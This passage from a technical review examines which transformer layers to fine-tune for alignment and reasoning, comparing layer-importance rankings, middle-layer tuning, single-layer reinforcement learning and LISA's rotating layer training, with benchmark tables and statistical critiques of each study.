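| All | 4.68 | 6.25 | 61.95 |
| Top 75%, Mistral's ranking | 4.87 | 6.42 | 62.14 |
| Top 75%, Llama 2's ranking | 4.72 | 6.29 | 62.10 |
| Top 30%, Mistral's ranking | 4.75 | 6.27 | 61.89 |
| Top 30%, Llama 2's ranking | 4.60 | 6.11 | 61.77 |
| Top 20%, Mistral's ranking | 4.53 | 6.12 | 61.83 |
| Top 10%, Mistral's ranking | 4.39 | 5.99 | 62.09 |

The model matched LoRA in every comparison when 30% of the matrices were fine-tuned, and gradually fell behind when fewer were. The comparison doesn't include the untuned model, so it doesn't show what fraction of LoRA's improvement selective tuning recovers.

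There is no random control at 30%, where it would be most informative, so the nearest substitute is the ranking borrowed from another model. Only about half of the layers in its bottom quarter are also in the bottom quarter of Mistral's own ranking, yet it still brought the model within 0.08 points of LoRA on every layer. Mistral's own ranking was better by 0.15 points at both cut-offs, so the measurement is probably worth something, but most of the result holds with the borrowed ranking.

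Shi and colleagues ran a similar test with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. Llama 2-7B, tuned on LIMA, scored 2.98 on MT-Bench when they trained all the matrices, 3.19 when they trained 75% and 3.01 when they trained 30%. Training 30% of the matrices cut QLoRA's memory use by 32% and the time per step by 19%. With full fine-tuning instead of QLoRA, training 30% cut memory by 59%, from 79 GiB to 33 GiB, but time by only 23%, perhaps because some of the chosen matrices lie near the input.

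The evidence that this extends to reasoning is weaker. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Shi and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 between the layer rankings from two small sets of worked mathematics solutions, LIMO and s1.1. Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter of layers while training on LIMO raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 77% to 79%, a gain of about one standard error. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the score rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, or from four problems solved to five.

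### Choosing layers before training

ILA has to tune the model once before it can say what to tune. A cheaper approach measures gradients in the pretrained model and chooses from those. Saket (2026), in *Aletheia*, passes five batches of training data through the model and adds up the size of each layer's gradient:

$$g_\ell = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell} \mathcal{L}(x_b) \right\rVert_2$$

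Here $\theta_\ell$ is all the weights of layer $\ell$, which now means a whole transformer layer, and $x_b$ is a batch. Aletheia trains LoRA additions only in the half of the layers with the largest totals. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (Liu and Litman, 2026) repeats the same kind of measurement during training, so its selection of layers can change.

Saket tuned 14 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on instruction data with three seeds each. Across the ten models he timed, training with LoRA in only the selected layers took 16% to 28% less time than with LoRA in every layer, and 23% less on average. The speedup is solid, but it is little evidence about the choice of layers, because leaving LoRA out of any half of them would save most of that time.

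To check for forgetting, Saket compared the change in MMLU score after each kind of tuning. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most from tuning only half the layers, ending 2.2 points lower than with standard LoRA, while TinyLlama ended 1.8 points higher. These differences are too small to show a real effect, because he used only 200 MMLU questions and each score has a standard error of around 3 points. Three of the ten models, including Llama-3.1-70B, did no better than guessing before tuning, so MMLU could not measure forgetting in them. On arithmetic and programming problems, the differences went in both directions.

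None of these benchmarks tests instruction following, which is what the models were trained to do. The closest measure is the loss on held-out instruction data. Saket trained the selected layers for 250 steps, against 200 for standard LoRA, to use up the time saved, but the held-out loss was still 18% higher for Qwen2.5-3B, 15% higher for Qwen2.5-7B and 10% higher for Llama-3.1-8B. *Aletheia* treats this as acceptable because the benchmark scores held up, but they would also have held up if the model had learned nothing.

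Saket also found that the selected half usually accounted for over 80% of the total gradient, and inferred that the remaining layers mostly pass information through. A large gradient at the start of training shows that small changes to a layer would alter the loss quickly, but not how far the loss would fall after hundreds of steps. There is also evidence that gradient size is misleading under GRPO.

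### How much selection adds to chance

Saket ran no random-layer control, but several other experiments did. They are not about alignment, though they test the same methods of choosing.

*GAST* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) selects training examples as well as layers. For every layer, it compares the gradient from each example in a batch with the average gradient from a few reference examples, and is more likely to choose examples whose gradients point the same way. A question might therefore train the early layers but not the late ones. On eight commonsense question sets, Llama-7B averaged 74.7% with ordinary LoRA and 77.5% with GAST. Random pairings of examples and layers produced 61% of that gain, reaching 76.4%. When the method always took the best-matching examples, the average fell to 66.4%, 10 points below random pairing. Yao and colleagues suggest that the reference examples were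 too few to represent the task.

Their comparison of methods that select only layers gave a similar result. Training random subsets of layers gave 75.8%, and choosing layers by importance gave 76.5%. In a smaller test on a scheduling task, *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) placed LoRA in eight of the 36 layers of Qwen 2.5 3B. Accuracy was 39.8% with layers chosen by their activations and 40.7% with random layers, and results varied by about 3 points between runs.

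The best case for selecting layers comes from measuring what the model retains after tuning. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare the vectors entering and leaving each layer, and apply LoRA only to the layers that change the vectors' direction most. This takes one forward pass and no gradients, but ranks the layers much as a gradient-based sensitivity measure does, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics, then tested it on commonsense questions that the training had not covered.

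| LoRA placed in | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| No layers (untuned) | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| All layers | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Random layers | 51.4 | 27.1 |
| Selected layers, same number | 52.2 | 31.8 |

The choice of layers hardly affected how well the model learned the task, but it made a difference of nearly 5 points in how well the model preserved other abilities. Pang and colleagues report that selection beat random choice on both measures in their three other models too. The commonsense score may partly reflect whether a model answers in the expected format, since training Llama-3-8B on code raised it from 32.0 to 61.7. Even so, the result suggests that experiments that measure only the target score could miss the main benefit of choosing layers well.

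Sensitivity in these models was highest in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again at the end. A method that tunes the most sensitive layers would tend to leave the middle of the network frozen.

Ranking is also limited because layers may work together in ways that individual scores do not capture. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) could test this exhaustively because its model, an image classifier, had only seven groups of layers. Retraining the three groups with the largest gradients came 11th among the 35 possible choices of three. One group that ranked sixth out of seven on its own was in all of the three best combinations. The gradient measurement did identify groups that were harmful to retrain, so its extremes were informative. Llama-2-7B has 225 matrices, which is too many to test every combination, so the only practical check is to test a good number of random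 ones.

### From a stable ranking to a necessary one

Shi and colleagues interpret the agreement between datasets as a sign that alignment teaches a model much the same thing whatever the data. That may be so, but the agreement may have a simpler source in the pretrained model. All the runs start from the same weights, and if those weights make some matrices easier to change usefully than others, almost any tuning will change the same ones. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues examined models before fine-tuning, without any tuning data, to find layers where the internal representations shift sharply. These were also the layers that fine-tuning later affected most.

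Comparing a model's layer ranking for alignment with its ranking for an unrelated task would help distinguish the two explanations. Shi and colleagues' experiments do not allow this comparison, because they studied alignment in Llama and Mistral models and reasoning in Qwen.

When Llama 2 and Mistral are tuned on the same data, their importance rankings agree more than chance would predict, but much less than the rankings for one model tuned on different datasets. The ranking therefore seems to depend mostly on the individual model. If instruction following required changes at particular places in a transformer, the two models should give similar rankings, because they have the same layout. A defender of ILA can accept this and argue that pretraining puts the relevant machinery in different places in different models, so each has its own set of necessary matrices.

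The controls make even that weaker claim doubtful. In the Llama 2-7B runs, the random quarter of matrices that was frozen would have included, on average, about 42 of the 169 that ILA ranked as important, yet MT-Bench scores fell by only 0.02 and 0.09 points. The other matrices apparently compensated. ILA's scores would not predict this, because they are calculated on the assumption that every other change stays as it is.

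Shi and colleagues tested only training the top-ranked matrices while freezing the rest. Their success shows that those matrices are sufficient, but not how many other sets would have worked as well. To show that the model needs the top-ranked matrices, an experiment would have to freeze them, train the lowest-ranked 30% with a learning rate tuned for that group, and find that the model fails to learn.

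## The view that the middle layers matter most

The middle-layers view recommends tuning the middle of the network, which tends to stay frozen when the most sensitive layers are chosen. Its supporters agree that tuning usually changes the late layers most, but they consider this risky because a layer that changes a lot may overwrite what it learned in pretraining. They think the middle layers, which change less, can learn from new training without losing old abilities.

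Most of the evidence comes from two papers published in July 2026. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and compared different segments of the network. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning and trained one layer at a time.

### Where supervised fine-tuning changes a model

Zhao and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They chose these families to study SFT without later preference optimisation.

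They gave both versions the same texts and used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the resulting vectors at each layer. CKA is 1 when two sets of vectors arrange the texts the same way relative to one another, and falls as the arrangements diverge. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer.

They also fine-tuned the models themselves and measured how far each layer's attention weights moved:

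$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \lVert W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2}$$

The sum runs over the four attention matrices of layer $l$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In OLMo2-13B, this distance was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer.

The weight measurement is the better guide to where training changed the model. A vector at layer 60 includes the effects of changes in all 59 layers before it, so the two versions' vectors could differ more with depth even if tuning had changed every layer equally. The amount of change in the weights differs between early and late layers by only about a factor of two. The weight measurement leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which hold two thirds of a layer's weights in Llama-2-7B.

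Not all models follow this pattern. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) found that the largest LoRA changes were in the last eight layers of the Qwen3 8B model, but were split between the first few and last few layers of the 14B and 32B models.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that late layers change most because the error signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it propagates backward. Merchant and colleagues had raised the same possibility for BERT, and gave it as a reason not to assume that the layers that change most are the ones that need to change.

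### Swapping layers between the two versions

Zhao and colleagues tested which changes matter by moving blocks of layers between the pretrained and tuned versions of a model. If a block from the tuned model improves the pretrained one, the changes in that block are useful without the changes in the other layers.

In their example with OLMo2-13B on MMLU, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001 and replacing the last fifth by 0.002, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They report the same inverted U, with the best results in the middle, across models and benchmarks.

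These effects are too small to support strong conclusions. Even with all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, a score has a standard error of about 0.004. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but a difference of 0.003 is still only about 42 questions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are marginal and attribute this to how similar the two versions are.

MMLU is also a poor benchmark for this purpose because supervised tuning barely changes the score. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, full tuning moved Llama-2-7B's score by 0.2 points. A swap can't show where an improvement comes from if there is almost no improvement, and the large improvement from instruction tuning is in following instructions.

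Swapping layers also tests something different from partial training, because the transplanted layers were trained alongside other tuned layers and now have to work with pretrained ones. Zhao and colleagues think late layers depend especially closely on their neighbours, which would explain why replacing them does harm. If so, the harm comes from the mismatch, and late layers trained next to frozen neighbours would not have this problem.

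### Training one segment at a time

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem by training the layers in place. They divided each model into five equal segments and put LoRA in some of them. They call the version that trains the middle "Mid-Block Efficient Tuning". Each run has a five-digit code, with one digit per segment starting at the input, where 1 means the segment has LoRA and 0 means it stays frozen. For example, 11111 is ordinary LoRA in every layer, 10000 trains only the first fifth, and 00001 trains only the last fifth.

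The five-digit codes are more reliable than the paper's verbal labels. The main text calls 10000 the bottom segment, but an appendix calls it the top. The main text also calls 01000 "upper-middle", though it is the second fifth from the input.

The table shows the GSM8K scores that they single out, as percentages.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best middle setting | First or last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
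| OLMo2-1B | 19 | – | 13.5 (00001) |
| OLMo2-7B | 28 | 37.5 (01000) | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 27 | 30 (01110) | 22 (10000) |
| OLMo2-32B | 29 | 32 (01100) | 25 (10000) |

For the 7B model, training a fifth of the layers beat training all of them by 9.5 points, reported as 10.2% in the abstract. On GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 problems, the standard error of the difference between two scores is under 2 points, so this gap is far too large to be sampling error. The 3-point gains for the 13B and 32B models are less than two standard errors.

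Even those gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the best setting differs between models and Zhao and colleagues identified it from the same scores they report. There are 31 ways to choose one or more of five segments, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than that setting's true value. They acknowledge that they chose the range from 20% to 80% of depth empirically. A stronger test would choose the segment using some models and then try it on others.

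It is also unclear how many weights each run trained. The paper says that the number stayed nearly constant across settings, but also that the middle setting used fewer on the 32B model. The number of weights LoRA adds is proportional to its rank and to the number of layers it is applied to, and the experiments used ranks of 8 and 64. Applying LoRA to one fifth of the layers at rank 64 trains 1.6 times as many weights as applying it to all the layers at rank 8. At equal ranks, it trains one fifth as many, so the number is not close to constant in either case. If the middle segment had the higher rank, rank could account for some of its advantage over ordinary LoRA.

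The comparison with the edge layers is also uneven for the larger models. On OLMo2-13B, the setting that performs better trains three fifths of the layers, while the other trains one fifth.

The baseline looks weak. With LoRA in every layer, the 32B model scored 29% and the 7B model 28%, although a model more than four times as large should be much better at school arithmetic. A problem in the training or scoring seems to have lowered the larger models' scores. Training fewer layers can limit the damage from a poor training run, and so look better than training more of them, as happened when Shi and colleagues froze layers in an overtrained Llama 2.

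Finally, the layers that matter for GSM8K may be specific to arithmetic. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, concluded that pretraining determines which layers matter for mathematical reasoning and that post-training does not change this. A gain from training those layers would then show where the model does mathematics, but not where it learns to follow instructions.

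### Toxicity and retained knowledge

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues report an experiment outside mathematics. They divided OLMo2-13B into ten segments of four layers, trained each separately and tested the model on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements used to check whether a system can recognise subtle hate speech.

| Trained segment (depth from the input) | ToxiGen accuracy |
|---|---|
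| 0–10% | 45.0% |
| 10–20% | 45.9% |
| 20–30% | 46.9% |
| 30–40% | 47.6% |
| 40–50% | 47.7% |
| 50–60% | 47.5% |
| 60–70% | 45.0% |
| 70–80% | 42.2% |
| 80–90% | 39.7% |
| 90–100% | 38.2% |

The smooth curve is more convincing than a single high-scoring segment would be, but it does not match the claim that the layers between 20% and 80% of depth form one good region. The scores are nearly flat over the first 60% of depth and then fall steeply. The segment at 60–70% did no better than the first 10% of the network, and the one at 70–80% did worse than any segment in the first half.

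With around 1,000 test statements, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. That makes the best middle segment's 2.7-point advantage over the first segment uncertain, but the drop of nearly 10 points at the output end is clear. With three segments instead of ten, the differences almost disappeared, and the scores were 46.5%, 47.2% and 45.5% from first to last.

All of these scores are below the roughly 50% that guessing would get if the model only has to say whether a statement is hateful. A model can score below chance by favouring one answer, so the curve may reflect how each segment shifted that bias more than how well the model recognised hate speech.

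Zhao and colleagues also checked whether training the middle layers preserves what the model already knew. They measured perplexity on the texts of IFEval and MT-Bench. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower values mean the model predicts the text better.

| LoRA in OLMo2-13B | IFEval text | MT-Bench text |
|---|---|---|
| None (00000) | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| All layers (11111) | 14.70 | 13.76 |
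| First fifth (10000) | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Last fifth (00001) | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| Third and fourth fifths (00110) | 14.54 | 13.60 |

The middle setting stayed closest to the pretrained model, even though it trained twice as many layers as either edge setting. But the largest increase, from LoRA in every layer, was only 1.3%, so none of these runs caused much forgetting by this measure. A model that had learned very little would also stay close to the pretrained one. The check would be more informative if it used 01110, the setting that did best on GSM8K for this model, because readers could then compare how much the same run learned and forgot.

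IFEval and MT-Bench test instruction following, but here they serve only as sample text. Scoring each segment's answers on them would have tested the claim about alignment directly.

### Reinforcement learning in a single layer

Zhang and colleagues trained only one transformer layer at a time, with all the others frozen, and calculated each layer's recovery fraction, which they call its layer contribution.

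The experiments covered seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on mathematics, programming and multi-step agent tasks. They used GRPO and two variants of it. Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its correction for answer length, and GiGPO also compares individual steps within an agent's attempts. Training a single layer recovered most of the gain from full training and sometimes exceeded it. The best layers were in the middle of the network, and layers near either end recovered much less. The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, tasks, model families and algorithms.

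*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) cites this work and places the single layers that can recover the gains of full training at 39% to 47% of depth. In a model with 36 layers, that is roughly layers 14 to 17.

This is better evidence for the importance of the middle layers than the five-segment experiment. Each candidate is a single layer, so within a given model the number of trained weights is the same at every depth. The baseline is full training, and the pattern recurs across three algorithms. Gradient sizes would not have predicted this pattern, since *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) found that the gradient was spread almost evenly across the layers under GRPO.

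A high "contribution", however, means only that training the layer alone can produce most of the improvement. Full training may have made its important changes in other layers. Contributions are not shares of a total, because if five layers each recover 80% of the gain when trained alone, their contributions add up to 400%.

Reports that training a single layer beat full training also call for some caution. If all 36 layers of a model were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best layer would still be expected to score about two standard deviations above the average. But chance would not produce the same ranking on different tasks, so it can explain a narrow win over full training but not the advantage of the middle layers.

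The limit on answer length may also distort a layer's measured contribution. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally caps the number of tokens, and an answer that reaches the cap before giving a result scores zero. Suppose a model reaches the cap on 20% of problems and would have solved half of those with a higher cap. Learning to write shorter answers would then raise its score by 10 points without improving its reasoning. If full training gained 15 points, a layer that had learned only to shorten answers would have a contribution of 67%.

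An effect like this could make single-layer training look more powerful than it is. It would be a weaker explanation for why the middle layers do best, because late layers most directly influence the token that ends an answer and should readily learn brevity. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the share of unfinished answers before and after training, or by retesting the models with a much higher cap.

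The tasks also limit the conclusions about alignment that the result supports. Answers in mathematics and programming can usually be checked for correctness, and an agent's task has a definite goal. None of these tasks involves human preferences about tone, helpfulness or when to refuse. A model may need to change its intermediate calculations to solve more problems, but mainly its choice of words to sound more helpful. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out that tuning for preferences works best at a different depth.

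A small study of one game suggests that reinforcement learning can change how the middle layers represent a task. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to play noughts and crosses with GRPO. Before training, the internal vectors at layer 12, about 43% of the way through the network, separated board positions mainly by whose turn it was. After training, they separated them mainly by how far the game had progressed. A statistic for how cleanly the boards separated by turn fell from 5,285 to 316, while the same statistic for progress rose from 274 to 2,330. In the last layers, turn was again the main division.

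The depth agrees well with the single-layer results, but the evidence is indirect. The statistic comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the vectors, and t-SNE can distort distances. Changes in earlier layers could also have produced the new grouping at layer 12. When Nagar and Tan intervened on the vectors to find which layers determine the model's move, they identified the late layers, not the middle ones that reinforcement learning had reorganised.

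### Why a change has to come early enough

Jin and colleagues offer an explanation for why the depth of a trained layer matters. They gave models short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and asked for the value of D. Pretrained models could reliably follow only a few such lines. The researchers then froze Qwen3-8B and trained one small addition at the input of a single layer:

$$h \leftarrow s h + BAh$$

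Here $h$ is a token's vector, $s$ is a single number that stayed close to 1, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank 8. Ordinary LoRA modifies a weight matrix, but this method modifies the vector directly. It has 65,537 trained weights, less than 0.01% of the model. Applying it at layer 14 of 36 raised accuracy on 24-line programs from 15.5% to 99%.

The addition handles each token separately, so the frozen layers after it have to carry information from one line of the program to another. Jin and colleagues traced this to layers 16 to 22, where each line collects information from earlier lines about which chain of assignments it belongs to. When they blocked attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line it refers to, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between the two chains. Blocking the same connections in layers 23 to 29 had almost no effect.

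The limit is sharp. Moving the addition from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the number of lines Qwen3-8B could follow with at least 80% accuracy from 20.5 to 5.2. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which have 32 layers each, the limit fell between layers 12 and 15. Across nine models, it was at about 48% of depth, with an average error of just over two layers, though Jin and colleagues found that figure after seeing the results.

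Before the limit, the position mattered much less. Qwen3-8B solved 75% to 90% of 24-line programs with unfamiliar variable names when the additions were made anywhere from layer 6 to layer 19. The middle layers were essential because they performed the computation, but the trained weights could be added well before them.

A test on ordinary language gave similar results. Jin and colleagues trained standard LoRA in different parts of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Before training, the model answered 52.9% of 900 questions correctly.

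| LoRA placed in | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First nine layers | +9.0 |
| Second nine layers | +9.4 |
| Third nine layers | +4.9 |
| Last nine layers | −3.1 |
| First 21 layers | +11.0 |
| Last 15 layers | +0.4 |
| All 36 layers | +12.8 |

The four groups of nine layers have the same number of trained weights, so the differences in their results come from position. Training the first quarter worked as well as training the second, while training the last quarter made the model worse. Lowering the learning rate for the last 15 layers raised their gain only to 1.2 points, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain their poor results. OLMo-3-7B also gained almost nothing from training its later layers. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where LoRA in the last 17 layers still gave about half the gain from training every layer.

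These results suggest that training has to happen before or during the middle layers. This is a weaker claim than saying the middle layers are the best ones to train. The ToxiGen curve is nearly flat until 60% of depth and then falls, which fits the weaker claim at least as well.

The first layers may have scored low in Zhao and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' experiments because changing an early layer disturbs everything after it, so that training improves performance on the task but damages other processing. Jin and colleagues guarded against this by adding a penalty whenever the model's predictions on ordinary text moved away from the original model's. Early layers may be useful to train with such a penalty but risky to train without one, though nobody has yet tested the same early layers both ways.

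### When late layers get a second chance

Jin and colleagues also tested looped models, which pass each token's vector through the same stack of layers several times. In these models, a layer's position alone doesn't determine which layers run after it. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and normally runs them four times. With the addition at layer 20 in every loop, it could follow programs of at least 24 lines, because the middle layers ran again after each change except the last. With the addition at layer 20 in the final loop only, it could follow 2.6 lines, compared with 2.5 for the untrained model. With the addition at layer 6 in the final loop only, it could follow 21.6 lines.

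The number of remaining layers did not explain the difference. In the larger Ouro-2.6B, a final-loop addition at layer 24 left 24 layers to run, but the model could follow only 4.7 lines. The middle layers had already run, and the later layers could not replace them.

Ordinary models do not loop, but writing out their reasoning has a similar effect because each token they produce goes back through all the layers. The MuSiQue test used direct answers, which left little opportunity for this, so it was especially hard for late layers. Late layers should do better on tasks with written reasoning, as Qwen-3-32B's did on LinguaMap's mixed-language arithmetic.

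Fine-tuning only the late layers worked poorly on GSM8K in the five-segment experiment, even though models usually write out their steps on that benchmark, so writing out steps does not always help. In LinguaMap, Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to answer in the right language. A weaker model that has to learn better steps may need changes in the layers that work them out.

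### Safety training and translation

Safety training is a closer test of alignment tuning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) examines how to make a reasoning model safe without making it worse at reasoning. The experiment applied rank-1 LoRA to one feed-forward matrix in each chosen layer of a 14-billion-parameter model with 48 layers. It compared three windows of 16 layers: 5 to 20, 17 to 32 and 25 to 40.

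The middle window gave the best balance. Training only those layers matched all-layer training on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and came slightly behind on programming. The early and late windows were noticeably worse. The middle and late windows share layers 25 to 32, so the difference between them must come from training layers 17 to 24 instead of 33 to 40. Layers 17 to 24 are about a third to a half of the way through the network, close to where single-layer reinforcement learning works best.

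The paper connects this with earlier findings that the directions in a model's vectors associated with refusal are clearest in the middle layers. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, and a late layer may act too late to help with recognition. But the experiment covers only one kind of aligned behaviour in one model, and none of its three windows included the last eight layers.

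For translation, the best layers to train were at the two ends of the model. *LLaMAX2* (2025) reports tests of several combinations of early and late layers, and training the first four and the last fifteen worked best. Training the layer just before those fifteen made the results worse. This fits LinguaMap's account, in which the early layers convert different languages into a common form and the late layers convert the result back into a particular language. Translation depends heavily on both steps and may require little change to the layers in between.

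The middle layers are not always the best choice, even where they are a good one. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* compared its own method, which selects layers by measurement, with a rule that always trains a middle block, using Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. It reports that its method outperformed simple rules of this kind.

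## The view that layers can take turns: LISA and its successors

The other three views all choose a fixed subset of layers to train. In the fourth, layers take turns being trained, so memory use stays close to that of a small fixed subset while many more layers get some training by the end. The best-known method of this kind is LISA (layerwise importance sampled AdamW), which Pan and colleagues introduced. AdamW is a version of the Adam optimizer that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

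### How LISA chooses layers

LISA trains the embedding and the output head throughout. It also picks γ of the transformer layers between them at random, trains those for K steps, freezes them and picks again. In their main runs, Pan and colleagues set K to 10 and γ to 2 for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and K to 10 and γ to 4 for Llama-2-70B.

The "importance" in the name comes from a measurement. Pan and colleagues tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on Alpaca-GPT4, once with LoRA and once in full, and recorded the average size of each layer's weights over the $T$ steps of the run:

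$$w^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \theta_t^{(\ell)} \rVert_2$$

Here $\theta_t^{(\ell)}$ denotes the weights of layer $\ell$ after step $t$. Under LoRA, the norm of the embedding or the output head was often hundreds of times larger than the norms of the layers in between. No such gap stood out under full tuning.

They concluded that LoRA concentrates on the two ends of the network, and set out to imitate this without LoRA's low-rank restriction. One way would be to give each layer its own learning rate, lower where LoRA's norm is small. LISA instead keeps one learning rate and trains such layers less often, so that the average rate over the run comes out the same. The probability of training layer $\ell$ would then be

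$$p^{(\ell)} = \frac{\tilde{w}^{(\ell)}}{w^{(\ell)}}$$

where $\tilde{w}^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's norm under LoRA and $w^{(\ell)}$ its norm under full tuning.

This argument has two gaps. First, the norm measures the size of the weights, not how much training changed them, and a large matrix may hardly change. Measuring the change requires subtracting the pretrained weights, as Zhao and colleagues did for attention matrices. Second, it is unclear what $\theta$ stands for under LoRA. Fine-tuning changes pretrained weights so little that a layer's complete weights should have nearly the same norm under LoRA and full tuning. Since the two patterns differ so much, the LoRA norms for the middle layers probably cover only the small added matrices, which would make them a different quantity from the full-tuning norms.

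The other gap is between the formula and the algorithm, which does not use the measured ratios. LISA gives the embedding and head a probability of 1 and every transformer layer the same probability, γ divided by the number of layers. The measured norms affect only the decision to train the embedding and head all the time. Pan and colleagues chose γ to keep memory use from exceeding LoRA's, and they acknowledge that drawing the middle layers uniformly may not be the best strategy.

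Even the special treatment of the embedding and the head may be unnecessary. BAdam does not train any single part of the model for the whole run, and Liu and colleagues freeze the embedding and the head during fine-tuning, yet both methods come close to full tuning on several benchmarks.

LISA's middle layers also receive more training than their low probability of being selected would suggest. In Llama-2-7B, each layer is active for an average of one step in 16, but LISA's best learning rate was ten times the best one for full tuning. The sum of the learning rates applied to an average middle layer over the run is therefore about 63% of what it would be in full tuning. For the embedding and head, the sum is ten times the full-tuning value.

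Training Llama-2-70B with two active layers used up to 75 GB of memory per processor, compared with 79 GB for LoRA at rank 128, while full tuning did not fit on the same hardware. Pan and colleagues also report that a step on Llama-2-7B ran almost 2.9 times as fast as in full tuning. Skipping weight gradients would make a step only about 1.5 times as fast, because the error signal still has to travel back to the embedding, which leaves about two thirds of the usual computation. The rest of the speedup probably comes from having less optimiser data to update and move.

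### Better conversation, weaker arithmetic

For the main test, Pan and colleagues tuned four models for one pass over Alpaca-GPT4 and scored them on MT-Bench.

| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Full tuning | LISA | LISA's recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.25 | 1.90 | 2.21 | 2.57 | 138% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 4.85 | 166% |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.29 | 4.45 | 4.75 | 4.94 | 113% |
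| Llama-2-70B | 5.19 | 6.10 | 6.25 | 6.72 | 144% |

LISA beat full tuning on all four models, by 0.19 to 0.47 points. The smaller gaps are about one standard error for an 80-question test, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any single result. Mistral's recovery fraction of 166% means little, because full tuning gained only 0.32 points. On each of the three smaller models, three runs with different random layer draws scored within 0.13 points of each other, so LISA does not depend on a lucky draw.

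Much of LISA's lead over full tuning comes from writing, one of MT-Bench's eight categories. On the ten writing questions, LISA scored 6.55 on Llama-2-7B against 5.55 for full tuning, a gap that accounts for about two thirds of its overall lead. Writing accounts for about four fifths of the lead on Mistral and nearly half on Llama-2-70B. In reasoning, LISA was level with full tuning on Mistral and slightly behind it on both Llama models.

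On GSM8K, however, LISA did worse than full tuning. Llama-2-70B solved 54.8% of the problems before tuning on the benchmark's training set, 67.1% after full tuning, 61.1% after LISA and 59.4% after LoRA. LISA therefore achieved 51% of the gain from full tuning. Its 6-point shortfall is more than three standard errors, but its lead over LoRA could be due to chance. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, all three methods scored within a point of each other.

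Other experiments show a similar shortfall on GSM8K. In *GRASS*, Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on a collection of arithmetic problems. It scored 47.3% with full tuning and 42.9% with LISA, though the much smaller TinyLlama did slightly better with LISA. When Luo and colleagues tuned Llama 3-8B on mathematics, it scored 54.5% with full tuning and 48.1% with BAdam. BAdam still matched full tuning's average over six mathematics tests, because higher scores on the three multiple-choice tests made up for lower scores on the three that mostly require the model to work out an answer itself.

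Training layers in turn therefore seems to hurt performance when a model has to learn to solve problems, but to have little or no effect when it has to learn to converse. The difference may not appear with a small model or a short training run.

### How many layers a run reaches

LISA trains only two of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers at a time, but that does not make it a demonstration that two layers are enough. Each draw misses a given layer with probability 30/32, so after $n$ draws the probability that training has never touched the layer is

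$$\left(\frac{30}{32}\right)^{n}$$

The chance that a given layer has not yet been drawn is 52% after 10 draws and 4% after 50. On average, 10 draws reach about 15 of the 32 layers and 50 draws reach about 31, so a run trains far more of the model in total than at any one moment.

The ablation of γ and K on Llama-2-7B lets us see how the score changes with coverage. These runs lasted up to 122 steps. The number of draws and the expected coverage below follow from K and γ.

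| Layers per draw (γ) | Steps between draws (K) | Draws | Expected layers trained, of 32 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122 | 1 | 2 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 25 | about 5 | 9 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 5 | about 24 | 25 | 4.91 |
| 8 | 5 | about 24 | 32 | 5.11 |
| 8 | 1 | 122 | 32 | 4.94 |

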